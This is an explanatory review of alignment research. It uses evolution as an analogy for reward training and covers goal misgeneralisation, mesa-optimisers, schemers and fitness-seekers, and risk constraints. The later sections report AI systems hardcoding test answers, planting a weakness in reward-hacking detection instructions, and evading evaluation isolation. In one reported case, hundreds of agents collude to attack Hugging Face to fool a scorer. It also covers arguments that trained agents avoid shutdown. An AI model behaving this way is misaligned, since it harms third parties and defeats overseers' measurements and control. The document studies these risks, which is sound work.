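Dynomight's example of sperm donation is stronger evidence that people don't pursue fitness than the usual example, falling birth rates. Falling birth rates are ambiguous because parents might have fewer children in order to give each one a better start. One Dutch man donated sperm so often that he may have 1,000 biological children. Many other men could greatly increase their number of children this way with little effort or expense, but very few try.

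Kaj Sotala, whom Dynomight cites for a contrary view, denies that selection had a single target. Suppose a breeder likes pale moths and lets all of them breed, but only half of the dark ones. Pale moths then have twice the fitness of dark moths. If she comes to prefer dark moths to the same degree, the ratio reverses. She selects for colour, and fitness measures how strongly she favours each one. Similarly, dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones returned when the air cleared.

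On this view, selection gave people desires for food, sex, company, status and caring for children, and people still have them. Someone who has no children because she prefers other things is weighing evolved desires against one another, as her ancestors did. Developers can also reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala expects an AI system to follow its target more closely than people follow fitness.

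Dynomight replies that selection never favours a sub-goal for its own sake. Genes that help someone make attractive people laugh won't spread unless the laughter leads to children. Both descriptions fit the moths, because the test for which genes spread stays the same while the traits that pass it change. Similarly, a program being trained to play Go may at first benefit from a trick that beats weak opponents and later lose because of it, even though the reward is always for winning.

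Sotala is probably right that evolved desires persist, but his opponents can accept this. They worry that the same desires will have different results in new conditions. For example, if a developer rewards a system for answers that people approve of, the system could keep seeking approval but learn to get it by deceiving them.

Dynomight tries to separate the two questions by scoring how strongly modern people pursue seven sub-goals compared with their ancestors. Status gets 10 out of 10, parenting 7 and affiliation 6, and the average is 8.2. Dynomight takes this to mean that evolution failed mainly in how it divided fitness into sub-goals, not in making people care about them, but admits that the scores are made up. The list of sub-goals also comes from a 2010 model of human motives, so it would be unlikely to include a drive that had faded since the Stone Age.

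### Counting people

Cannell denies that evolution failed. He argues that humanity, measured by copies of its genes, is more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. For about 10,000 years, humans have reshaped the world in pursuit of proxies for fitness, and their numbers rose enormously as a result. He concludes that any misalignment must have had little net effect. He adds that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, such as those of intelligent dinosaurs. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, though, because we would also find none if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build anything.

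TekhneMakre objects that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection spread even as mean fitness fell to its lowest value. So selection doesn't reliably increase population size. Population size also doesn't show what people want, because technology makes people more powerful, and for a time more numerous, whatever their aims.

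Cannell calls the phrase "for a time" circular because it assumes the bad outcome that the argument is supposed to establish. TekhneMakre answers that people's intentions are already evidence, and that many people who could raise children deliberately avoid pregnancy. This seems a fair reply about what individuals are trying to do, but it doesn't show how the human population will change, which also depends on who has children now. If a wish for large families is partly heritable, it will spread, although cultures may change much faster than genes.

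Cannell grants that individuals vary widely but argues that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly all of its members are almost completely misaligned. Suppose each of 10,000 agents gives a weight of 0.1 to a shared goal, while its private aims push in random directions with a standard deviation of 1. The private aims outweigh the shared goal in a typical agent, but they mostly cancel in the average over all the agents, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01, while the shared goal still has a weight of 0.1.

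This cancelling depends on the agents being independent. Copies of one trained model would have the same private aims, so averaging over 10,000 copies would not cancel them. Cannell accepts that his comparison breaks down if a single AI system takes over the world. He compares that case to one medieval person gaining powerful magic, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on human fitness. He considers the remaining risk of doom high, but thinks such a takeover unlikely.

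By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer says that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no view about which futures are good, and suggests two other terms. An agent is "selection-misaligned" if it pursues something other than what a process strongly selected for. It is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it acts against its maker's goals. Humans are selection-misaligned but not values-misaligned, because no agent made them. AI developers do have goals, so an AI system that pursues something other than its training target could be misaligned in both senses.

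### What selection and training can reach

Quintin Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that even if humans are a clear case of selection-misalignment, training may be too different from evolution for the case to count. Selection changes only genes, which set up a brain's structure, its drives and its ways of learning. Each animal then learns throughout its life, and most of what it learns is lost when it dies. Once culture let people pass on much more of their knowledge, human abilities grew far faster than genes could change.

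Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, directly adjusts the connections that produce a system's behaviour and keeps the results. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises Pope's view that such training is more like a single continuous lifetime, so there is no huge store of wasted learning that a simple trick could make available. He thinks developers could repeat the human case only if they deliberately built a second learner inside the system with aims that leave out human values, gave it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

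Evolution and AI development share some causes, but in an exchange under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope argues that these causes play different roles in the two processes. Someone could expect no alignment problems in AI and still predict what happened to humans.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI abilities must jump as human abilities did, but a weaker reason to expect trained systems to adopt their targets. Gradient descent can adjust every connection, but if sweetness and energy go together in every training example, the examples give it no more basis for favouring one over the other than selection had in the monkeys' forest. Beetles and shrikes are relevant to this narrower point because they show motives persisting after the link to fitness has broken. Humans are the only example supporting the larger claim that a general intelligence, once powerful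 enough, will act against the criterion that produced it.

In a January 2025 review of the debate, as *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes it, Steven Byrnes replaces evolution with an intelligent designer, "Ev", who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years. The comparison then depends less on the details of natural selection and more on how much a system learns and changes while nobody corrects it. Developers who inspect and retrain a system every few weeks are in a much better position than Ev, but their advantage shrinks if they let it keep learning from its own experience for long periods after training.

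It could shrink further if AI systems learn from one another. Dynomight thinks that people's remaining interest in having children comes in large part from culture, because parents who value children tend to pass that value on. AI systems that exchanged ideas might also develop a culture, and the ideas most likely to spread would be those that led systems to make more copies of themselves. Developers can choose the target of training, but they would not have chosen self-copying as a target.

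## AI agents trained on average reward

A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning chooses a reward, and the training algorithm raises its average. Suppose training includes episode e with probability p(e), and the agent's policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions, earns a mean total reward of R(π, e) there. The expected return is

J(π) = Σ p(e) R(π, e).

The algorithm never calculates this sum in full. It lets the agent act in a sample of episodes, and for each action it adds up the rewards that followed:

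G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. G is the return on that action. The algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network to make actions with high returns more likely, and over many rounds this usually raises J.

Rare episodes barely affect the expected return J, because J is an average over the training distribution. Two policies that act alike throughout that distribution have the same J, even if they would act differently elsewhere.

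Maier and colleagues give three reasons why a trained model doesn't satisfy its objective, although people often assume it does. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and the algorithm stops before it finds the best network for those data. All three errors would remain even if the reward captured the developer's goal exactly. Because any error makes the assumption false, its failure doesn't show that the errors are large or harmful.

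### Doors and red objects

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red objects both earn 1 every time. In a new maze with a blue door and a red ball, the door-seeking agent still earns 1, but the other goes to the ball and earns nothing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem.

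If one training maze in 1,000 had a blue door and a red ball, the agent that heads for doors would have an expected return of 1, and the other agent 0.999. Training might end before such a small difference had any effect.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two gaps. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the developer's goal, V, and the reward, U, where a Goodhart effect can arise. Inner alignment concerns the gap between the reward and whatever the trained agent pursues. In the red-door case, the inner gap arises because two aims earn the same expected return, so the reward does not determine which one the agent learns to pursue.

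A trained agent may not pursue any objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible networks. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective a mesa-objective.

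The mesa-objective differs from the behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. A system has a behavioural objective if it behaves as if it were optimising something, so even the hanging chain has one.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created ties of this kind in video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the experimenters put it in a random place that the agent could reach.

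The trained agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than the reward. An agent that fell into a pit would show a failure of ability instead.

The agent often hits the coin by accident on its way. In a later experiment with CoinRun, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A program that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava, so a success rate of nearly 60 per cent is hardly any evidence that it pursues coins.

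Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2 per cent of them made the agent far more likely to go for the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 40 per cent of those levels, it loses only 0.8 per cent of its expected return, yet a gap of about that size was enough to change the behaviour that training usually produced.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins throughout the level, so training did not need to include every position. The average reward placed no weight on coins in the other four fifths, so it did not constrain the agent's behaviour there. The agent collected those coins because of how its network happened to generalise.

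In a maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to the corner. The experimenters then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. Going to the cheese now earned more reward on average than going to the corner, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

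In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Neither choice was right, because nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must come from the network or the training method.

The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys didn't let it open more chests, and collecting them delayed the reward. With γ = 0.99, for example, a chest opened 100 steps later is worth 37 per cent as much.

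In all of these tests, the experimenters deliberately broke the link between the reward and the agent's apparent aim by moving the coin or adding keys. Optimisation did not break it. The results are therefore cases of underdetermination exposed by new conditions, not Goodhart effects. They also come from simple games.

These results also do not show that the agents were mesa-optimisers. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of reward-maximising agents than under a mixture of policies with no goal. An agent with a fixed tendency to move right could pass this behavioural test without doing any search. The CoinRun agent may not even have had a single apparent aim, because its actor, which chose the moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward during training, learned different proxies.

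### Goals that training leaves open

Suppose a trained agent does have a goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards in training. It assumes that the agent learns one of these goals, and then considers a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or avoid shutting down. It proves that, under its assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutting down.

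In a simplified example, shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent reach any of nine others. Training included none of the ten, so goals compatible with training can rank them in any order. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent stays on in nine cases out of ten.

The argument depends on how training selects a goal from the set. The agent's preference for yellow gems over red lines wasn't random, and a different bias could favour shutting down. Developers can also include shutdown in training, which removes some goals from the set.

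In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained on reward do not, by default, pursue reward itself. The training algorithm uses reward to change the network, but the agent need not observe or calculate it when acting. The CoinRun agent, for instance, chooses its moves from the pixels on the screen. On this view, reward shapes an agent's habits and aims without necessarily becoming one of them, much as fitness shaped animals' taste for sugar.

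Turner's argument is convincing for the CoinRun agent, but it does not rule out reward-seeking. A language model trained on text about reinforcement learning can represent the idea of reward and reason about which answers would earn it. Whether training produces such a model is an empirical question.

### Three ways to be fit

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model to compare these possibilities. It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, the computations inside a network that influence what it does. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes during training help it to influence the system's behaviour after release. Fitness here is a property of a pattern, not of an organism or the whole network.

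In the model, an action earns reward, which strengthens the pattern behind the action. Strong patterns influence the system after release, and that influence can give them power over later events. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, describes three families of motives that could all be about equally fit.

- **Fitness-seekers** aim at influence after release, or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
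- **Schemers** aim at something further along the chain, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives that together produce the behaviour training selects.

Suppose a test for some code has a bug that lets wrong code pass. A fitness-seeker exploits the bug to score well. A schemer exploits it to survive training and be free to act later. A kludge exploits it because exploiting bugs has worked before. Like the three monkeys that ate the same fruit, all three do equally well, so which one training produces depends on other properties of the network and training method.

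Redwood Research suggests that simplicity may be one such reason. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so training strengthens that goal in more situations than it would a narrow habit. A schemer also needs reasoning about when to stop seeking fitness, which it never uses in training. If that reasoning is lost through disuse, the schemer could become a fitness-seeker.

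However, an agent that aims to score well still has to know how to program, read instructions and guess how someone will mark its work, and this knowledge may take up nearly all of the network. If so, replacing a set of habits with one short goal would simplify the network only slightly. Redwood Research itself considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

### Kinds of fitness-seeker

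The table lists the idealised kinds of motive that Redwood Research distinguishes. Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives with blurred boundaries.

| Motive | What it aims at | How it fares under selection |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | The reward for the current episode | Well in training, but tests for misalignment will probably expose it at first |
| Return on the action | The discounted reward that follows the current action | As well as the first if one reward comes at the end, and sometimes better otherwise |
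| Influence after release | Having its own pattern do the work in deployment | Hardest to remove, because it gives up reward when earning it would lead to its removal |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that needs such influence | Also hard to remove, though it may lose reasoning that training never uses |
| Kludge | Many narrow things that worked in training | As well as the others in training, but its habits may not suit new conditions |

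If a language model gets a single reward at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, the return on every action equals that reward, so agents with the first two motives behave identically. Their behaviour can diverge when the training method treats actions differently.

Some methods limit how far one update can change the probability of an action. Suppose an action's probability rises in proportion to its return, but a return above 1 has no more effect than a return of 1. One option always returns 1, while another returns 15 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 1.5. An agent that maximises expected return picks the gamble, but on average the gamble gets only a tenth as much reinforcement as the safe option. Training then selects against agents that maximise expected return, its official objective, and favours patterns that act as if they sought reinforcement.

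A reward-seeker's behaviour after release is unclear, because there may no longer be any reward. It might act as though it were still in training, no matter how strong the evidence that it isn't. Or it might give reward less weight as it becomes more confident that training has ended, so that its other motives determine what it does. These two agents can have the same training record and behave quite differently after release.

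### Selecting against visible misbehaviour

Developers could look for reward-seekers with what Redwood Research calls honest tests. In these tests, developers put the system in an isolated setting, truthfully offer it control of its own training, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker that believes the offer should take it, even if this leads the developers to withdraw the system. An agent that aims for influence after release should refuse, because it most needs to avoid withdrawal.

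Suppose 100 candidate systems include 50 reward-seekers, 10 influence-seekers, 5 schemers and 35 systems with no such motive. An honest test exposes 45 of the 50 reward-seekers and no other systems, and the developers discard those 45. The misaligned share falls from 65 to 36 per cent, but the share of influence-seekers and schemers, which the test can't detect, rises from 15 to 27 per cent.

In this example the test helps overall, because it removes misaligned systems and adds none. Redwood Research emphasises the danger of training the systems until they pass. A reward-seeker might then learn to distrust honest tests, or training might replace it with an influence-seeker.

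In this account, good behaviour in a test is a proxy for good motives, and training systems to pass the test makes it a worse proxy, which is a Goodhart effect. The account also involves underdetermination, because several motives were equally fit before anyone tested for them. A better test would help with the first problem, but it would help with the second only if it created situations in which the motives lead to different behaviour.

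### A simulated population of models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a small simulation to isolate the part of this that needs no reasoning by the models. Each model has a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value v, its effect on the world, and a signal a, how well it scores on an alignment test. A belief with negative value and a positive signal counts as deceptive.

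Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs and averages their signals. A model's fitness, F, is its mean score over the questions. Models with higher fitness contribute more copies to the next generation, in proportion to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection. True value does not directly affect which models get copied.

In the simplest version, v and a follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. Eicher ran 50 simulations at each setting.

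| Measure at the end | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | About 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| True value | −0.028 | 0.398 |
| Share of deceptive beliefs | 34.7 per cent | 0 |

Final fitness stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 over the whole range of correlations, so someone who saw only the test scores could not tell whether a population's beliefs did any good.

The formula for normal errors explains these values. When v and a have equal variance, the expected value of a belief with signal a is ρ times a. If selection brings the average signal to about 0.4, the average value should be about 0.4ρ, which is 0 when ρ is 0 and 0.4 when ρ is 1. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

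Selection still makes deceptive beliefs more common when ρ is zero. A quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start, because half have negative value and half of those have a positive signal. Selection favours positive signals regardless of value. If about 69 per cent of the surviving beliefs have a positive signal and half of those have negative value, 35 per cent are deceptive, as Eicher found.

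A second version draws beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. The benign and deceptive clusters have equally high signals on average but opposite values. When deceptive beliefs made up 10 per cent of the total at the start, their share rose to about 32 per cent by the end, which Eicher calls troubling.

The first percentage counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the second counts every belief with negative value and a positive signal, which the other clusters can also produce. Selection cannot favour deceptive beliefs over benign ones here, because their signals are alike, but it can remove neutral beliefs. If the benign and neutral clusters shared the remaining 90 per cent equally, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive cluster's share only to 10/55, or 18 per cent. The rest of the apparent rise therefore probably comes from the change of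 measure.

The simulation mostly shows the effects of an imperfect proxy, though averaging is a second source of trouble. A model with signals of 0.4 on every belief can have the same fitness as one with a mixture of 1 and −0.2, so the score doesn't determine what a model believes. But the models never detect a test or conceal anything, and "deceptive" is only a name for a combination of two numbers, so the results can't show whether real systems would learn to deceive.

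### When cheating spreads

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current AIs routinely write expected test answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. It describes this misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

AI agents trained on average reward may do good work only where someone can check it. An agent's report on an AI system's safety might look thorough but miss the main danger, because the agent optimised for how the report would look to reviewers. This would be a Goodhart effect. Redwood Research gives two other possible explanations for poor work on tasks that are hard to check. The agent may never have had the feedback it needed to learn them, or it may not be trying very hard.

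In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real programming environments where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded. For example, when asked to write instructions that would help another model detect reward hacking, it deliberately included a weakness.

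The cheating is a proxy failure, because the tests passed although the code didn't work. The spread of misbehaviour beyond cheating is a separate result. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model earned reward for the same cheats in both cases, so the reward did not determine what else it learned from them.

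The weakened instructions have at least two possible explanations. Training may have given the model a lasting interest in cheating without getting caught, or the model may have learned that it was the kind of system that breaks rules and behaved accordingly. A desire for reward on the current episode alone explains them less well, because nobody was going to use the instructions to mark that episode. The researchers set out to produce a model that cheats, so the experiment shows that this behaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often.

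### One model, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that cheating can make a capability hard to measure. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
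|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, and METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's abilities. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup.

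A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 40 per cent if the evaluator excludes those five tasks.

Counting the five tasks as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved them without cheating. Leaving them out assumes they were no harder for it than the others, but a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve, in which case 40 per cent is too high. Leaving tasks out also means there are fewer results to average. METR lost all its data for several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why that interval is so wide.

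This is mainly a proxy failure, because the score stopped measuring ability once the model found other ways to raise it. Of the four variants, it is closest to the causal one, in which someone manipulates the measure. Averaging contributes little to the problem, except that a single time horizon doesn't show which tasks a model cheats on.

The cheating doesn't show what the model was pursuing, because a reward-seeker and a model with a habit of trying whatever makes tests pass would both cheat. METR adds that prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so some cases may reflect how the model read its instructions.

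METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was easy to see, because more dangerous tendencies would then probably be visible too. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable because selection can favour hidden motives, but it means that neither a rise nor a fall in visible cheating would clearly be good news.

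OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions in response. It still advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers 7 to 13 July.

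OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of computer security skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

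Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they spent days looking for ways to pass this check. They were therefore trying to raise a score that included a check the real scorer didn't make.

Here the proxy clearly diverged from the goal, because OpenAI wanted to know what the agents could do and the agents worked on the scorer instead. Their behaviour is also stronger evidence of reasoning about scores than ordinary cheating would be. A habit reinforced by training could explain why an agent exploits a familiar bug, but it doesn't easily explain a long effort to defeat a check that didn't exist.

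OpenAI had mistakenly given impossible tasks to many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat. If an honest attempt is certain to fail, any chance of success by cheating gives a higher expected score, so these agents faced unusual pressure to cheat. Their behaviour may be a poorer guide to how agents act when their tasks are possible. The impossible tasks don't explain all the agents' behaviour, though, since agents that came across the messages during the attack joined it within a short time in over 90 per cent of cases.

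The agents also gave different reasons for taking part. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, reports that in their written reasoning they most often mentioned learning about the scorer so that they could trick it. Other agents mentioned getting solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared tools and accounts. Knowing that 700 agents took part in the same attack therefore does not reveal why any particular one did.

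Some of the agents' behaviour isn't what we would expect from a simple reward-seeker. A few deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and Wijk and colleagues describe a general tendency to help other agents. An agent that cared only about its own current reward would have no reason to do this, and Redwood Research expects such an agent to inform on another copy if it would gain from this.

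The sacrifices have several possible explanations. Some agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Others may have pursued a broader aim, such as the success of the group. Cooperation may also be a habit from training on human writing or on shared tasks, which served a bad purpose in this setting. Agents seeking influence for their whole model would probably act the same way, but the investigators rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

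Written reasoning is useful evidence, though it may not include everything that drives an agent. The 700 agents provide less evidence than 700 independent cases would, because they were copies of nearly the same network and had read one another's messages. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal OpenAI model, with about 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators didn't study the training that produced these agents. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened such behaviour, and whether it appeared suddenly. If those runs rewarded similar cheating, the main problem would be that the reward was a poor proxy for what OpenAI wanted. If they rewarded only honest work, the agents' interest in the scorer would be something that a good average reward had not ruled out.

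## Objectives and limits that bind each agent or episode

A good average reward is compatible with many kinds of agent behaviour, so researchers have looked for ways to constrain each agent or episode directly. In a team, even an agent that aims only to raise the average may be unable to tell which of its actions would do so.

### What a shared reward teaches one agent

Suppose 100 warehouse robots all receive the same reward G, the number of parcels the whole team delivers in an hour. Each robot's deliveries vary independently with a variance of 1. The variance of G is then 100, and each robot accounts for 1 per cent of it.

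One robot now tries a route that adds half a parcel an hour on average. After n hours on each route, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2v/n), where v is the variance of the reward. The half-parcel gain equals two standard errors when n = 32v. A robot that measures its own deliveries needs 32 hours on each route, while one that measures only G needs 3,200.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found a related problem when a single controller chose the actions of two agents. One agent learned a useful policy and the other became "lazy". While the second agent was still exploring, its mistakes interfered with the first and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from acting at all. Similarly, in a football team rewarded only for goals, a weaker player whose shots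 usually fail can learn not to shoot and never improve.

The team's reward may be exactly what the developer wants, so this need not be a Goodhart effect. The total simply doesn't show who earned it. Sunehag and colleagues therefore trained networks to split the team's expected future reward into one part per agent:

Q ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂).

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Training adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the team's reward, and each agent then chooses the action that maximises its own part. In one maze game, the team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. The network mostly learned which agent was about to earn the points, without being given this information.

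Across seven two-player tasks, agents with this split did much better than centralised controllers or agents that learned separately from the team's reward. But in a maze with one corridor, one agent stayed lazy until both used the same network weights. Shared weights caused problems in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's.

A sum of separate scores also can't represent every task. If a team earns 1 when its two robots choose different doors and 0 when they choose the same one, no two separate scores add up to the right reward in all four cases. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes later methods, such as QMIX, that combine the scores more flexibly. These methods still assume that what is best for each agent is consistent with what is best for the team.

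### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewarding each agent for its effect on the total. Let z be the actions of all the agents, z₋ᵢ the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ a default action such as doing nothing. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

For the parcel robots, Dᵢ is the number of parcels robot i delivers, and the noise from the other 99 cancels out.

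Difference rewards are more useful when agents' efforts overlap. Suppose three robots search a house and G is the number of rooms searched. Two robots search the kitchen and one searches the hall, so G is 2. Without the hall robot, G would be 1, so that robot's reward is 1. If either kitchen robot were removed, G would still be 2, so each of them gets 0. If one kitchen robot moves to the bedroom, G rises to 3 and that robot's reward rises to 1.

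*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a reward "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever the reward increases. Difference rewards always have this property, because the agent's own action has no effect on the term subtracted. They are also usually more "learnable" than a shared reward, meaning they depend more on the agent's own action and less on everyone else's. But other agents usually still affect them. For example, a robot that searches the kitchen earns 1 or 0 depending on whether another robot is there. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a team's rewards cannot in general be both factored and perfectly learnable for every agent.

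The default can be something other than inaction. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* also describes subtracting the average of G over all the actions the agent could have taken. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* reports that using a single default makes the reward less learnable than using this average, but typically far more learnable than a shared reward.

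Either way, someone must work out what G would have been if the agent had acted differently. This is easy in a simulator that the developer can rerun, but Sunehag and colleagues point out that it can be impractical elsewhere because it requires knowing the state of the whole system.

Difference rewards also don't help agents that can succeed only together. If a crate needs two robots to lift it and neither has gone to it, a robot that goes alone gets a difference reward of zero. Any change in one agent's action changes its Dᵢ and G by the same amount, so if no agent can raise G by acting alone, none can raise its difference reward that way either. If G is a poor proxy, difference rewards help each agent raise it faster.

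### Limits on what an episode may cost

With a single agent, the concern is often that a few episodes go very badly. Suppose each episode has a cost C, such as damage to property. A common approach is to maximise the expected return subject to

E[C] ≤ d.

If d is 1, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 per cent of episodes and 100 in the rest meets the constraint exactly. The table compares it with two other policies that have the same mean cost.

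| Policy | Mean cost | Chance of a cost above 10 | Mean cost in the worst 5 per cent of episodes | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always costs 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Costs 20 in 5 per cent of episodes | 1 | 5 per cent | 20 | 20 |
| Costs 100 in 1 per cent of episodes | 1 | 1 per cent | 20 | 100 |

A chance constraint limits how often the cost may exceed some level c:

P(C > c) ≤ δ.

*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-Based Markov Decision Processes* argues for a similar criterion in one-off decisions, where a high probability of reaching a certain level of satisfaction may matter more than the mean. The weakness of a chance constraint is that it doesn't limit how far the cost can exceed c. With c = 10 and δ = 2 per cent, the policy whose cost is sometimes 100 satisfies the constraint, while the one whose cost never exceeds 20 violates it. A policy whose cost was a million in 1 per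 cent of episodes could also satisfy it.

Conditional value at risk takes the size of bad outcomes into account. It is the mean cost in the worst share α of episodes, which one can calculate as

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }.

Conditional value at risk is the mean cost in the worst α of episodes. If α is 100 per cent, it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks to zero it approaches the highest possible cost. Limiting it also imposes a chance constraint. If the mean cost in the worst 5 per cent of episodes is at most 10, then at most 5 per cent of episodes can cost more than 10. But conditional value at risk is still an average, so it can hide differences among the worst episodes. At α = 5 per cent it is 20 for both of the riskier policies in the table, while at 1 per cent it is 20 for one and 100 for the other.

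Criteria that depend on rare episodes are also hard to check. A thousand test episodes include only about ten from the worst 1 per cent, and *A Multilevel Simulation Optimization Approach for Quantile Functions* notes that accurate estimates may take a large number of simulation runs. If a policy never fails in n independent tests, a developer can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the result holds only while the policy faces the same mix of situations as in the tests.

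A worst-case constraint requires C ≤ c in every possible episode, however unlikely. It therefore binds each episode, but the developer has to know which episodes are possible. A delivery robot that moves among people can never rule out every collision, so a strict constraint might force it to stand still. If the developer leaves out the least likely episodes so that the robot can move, the constraint no longer limits C in those episodes.

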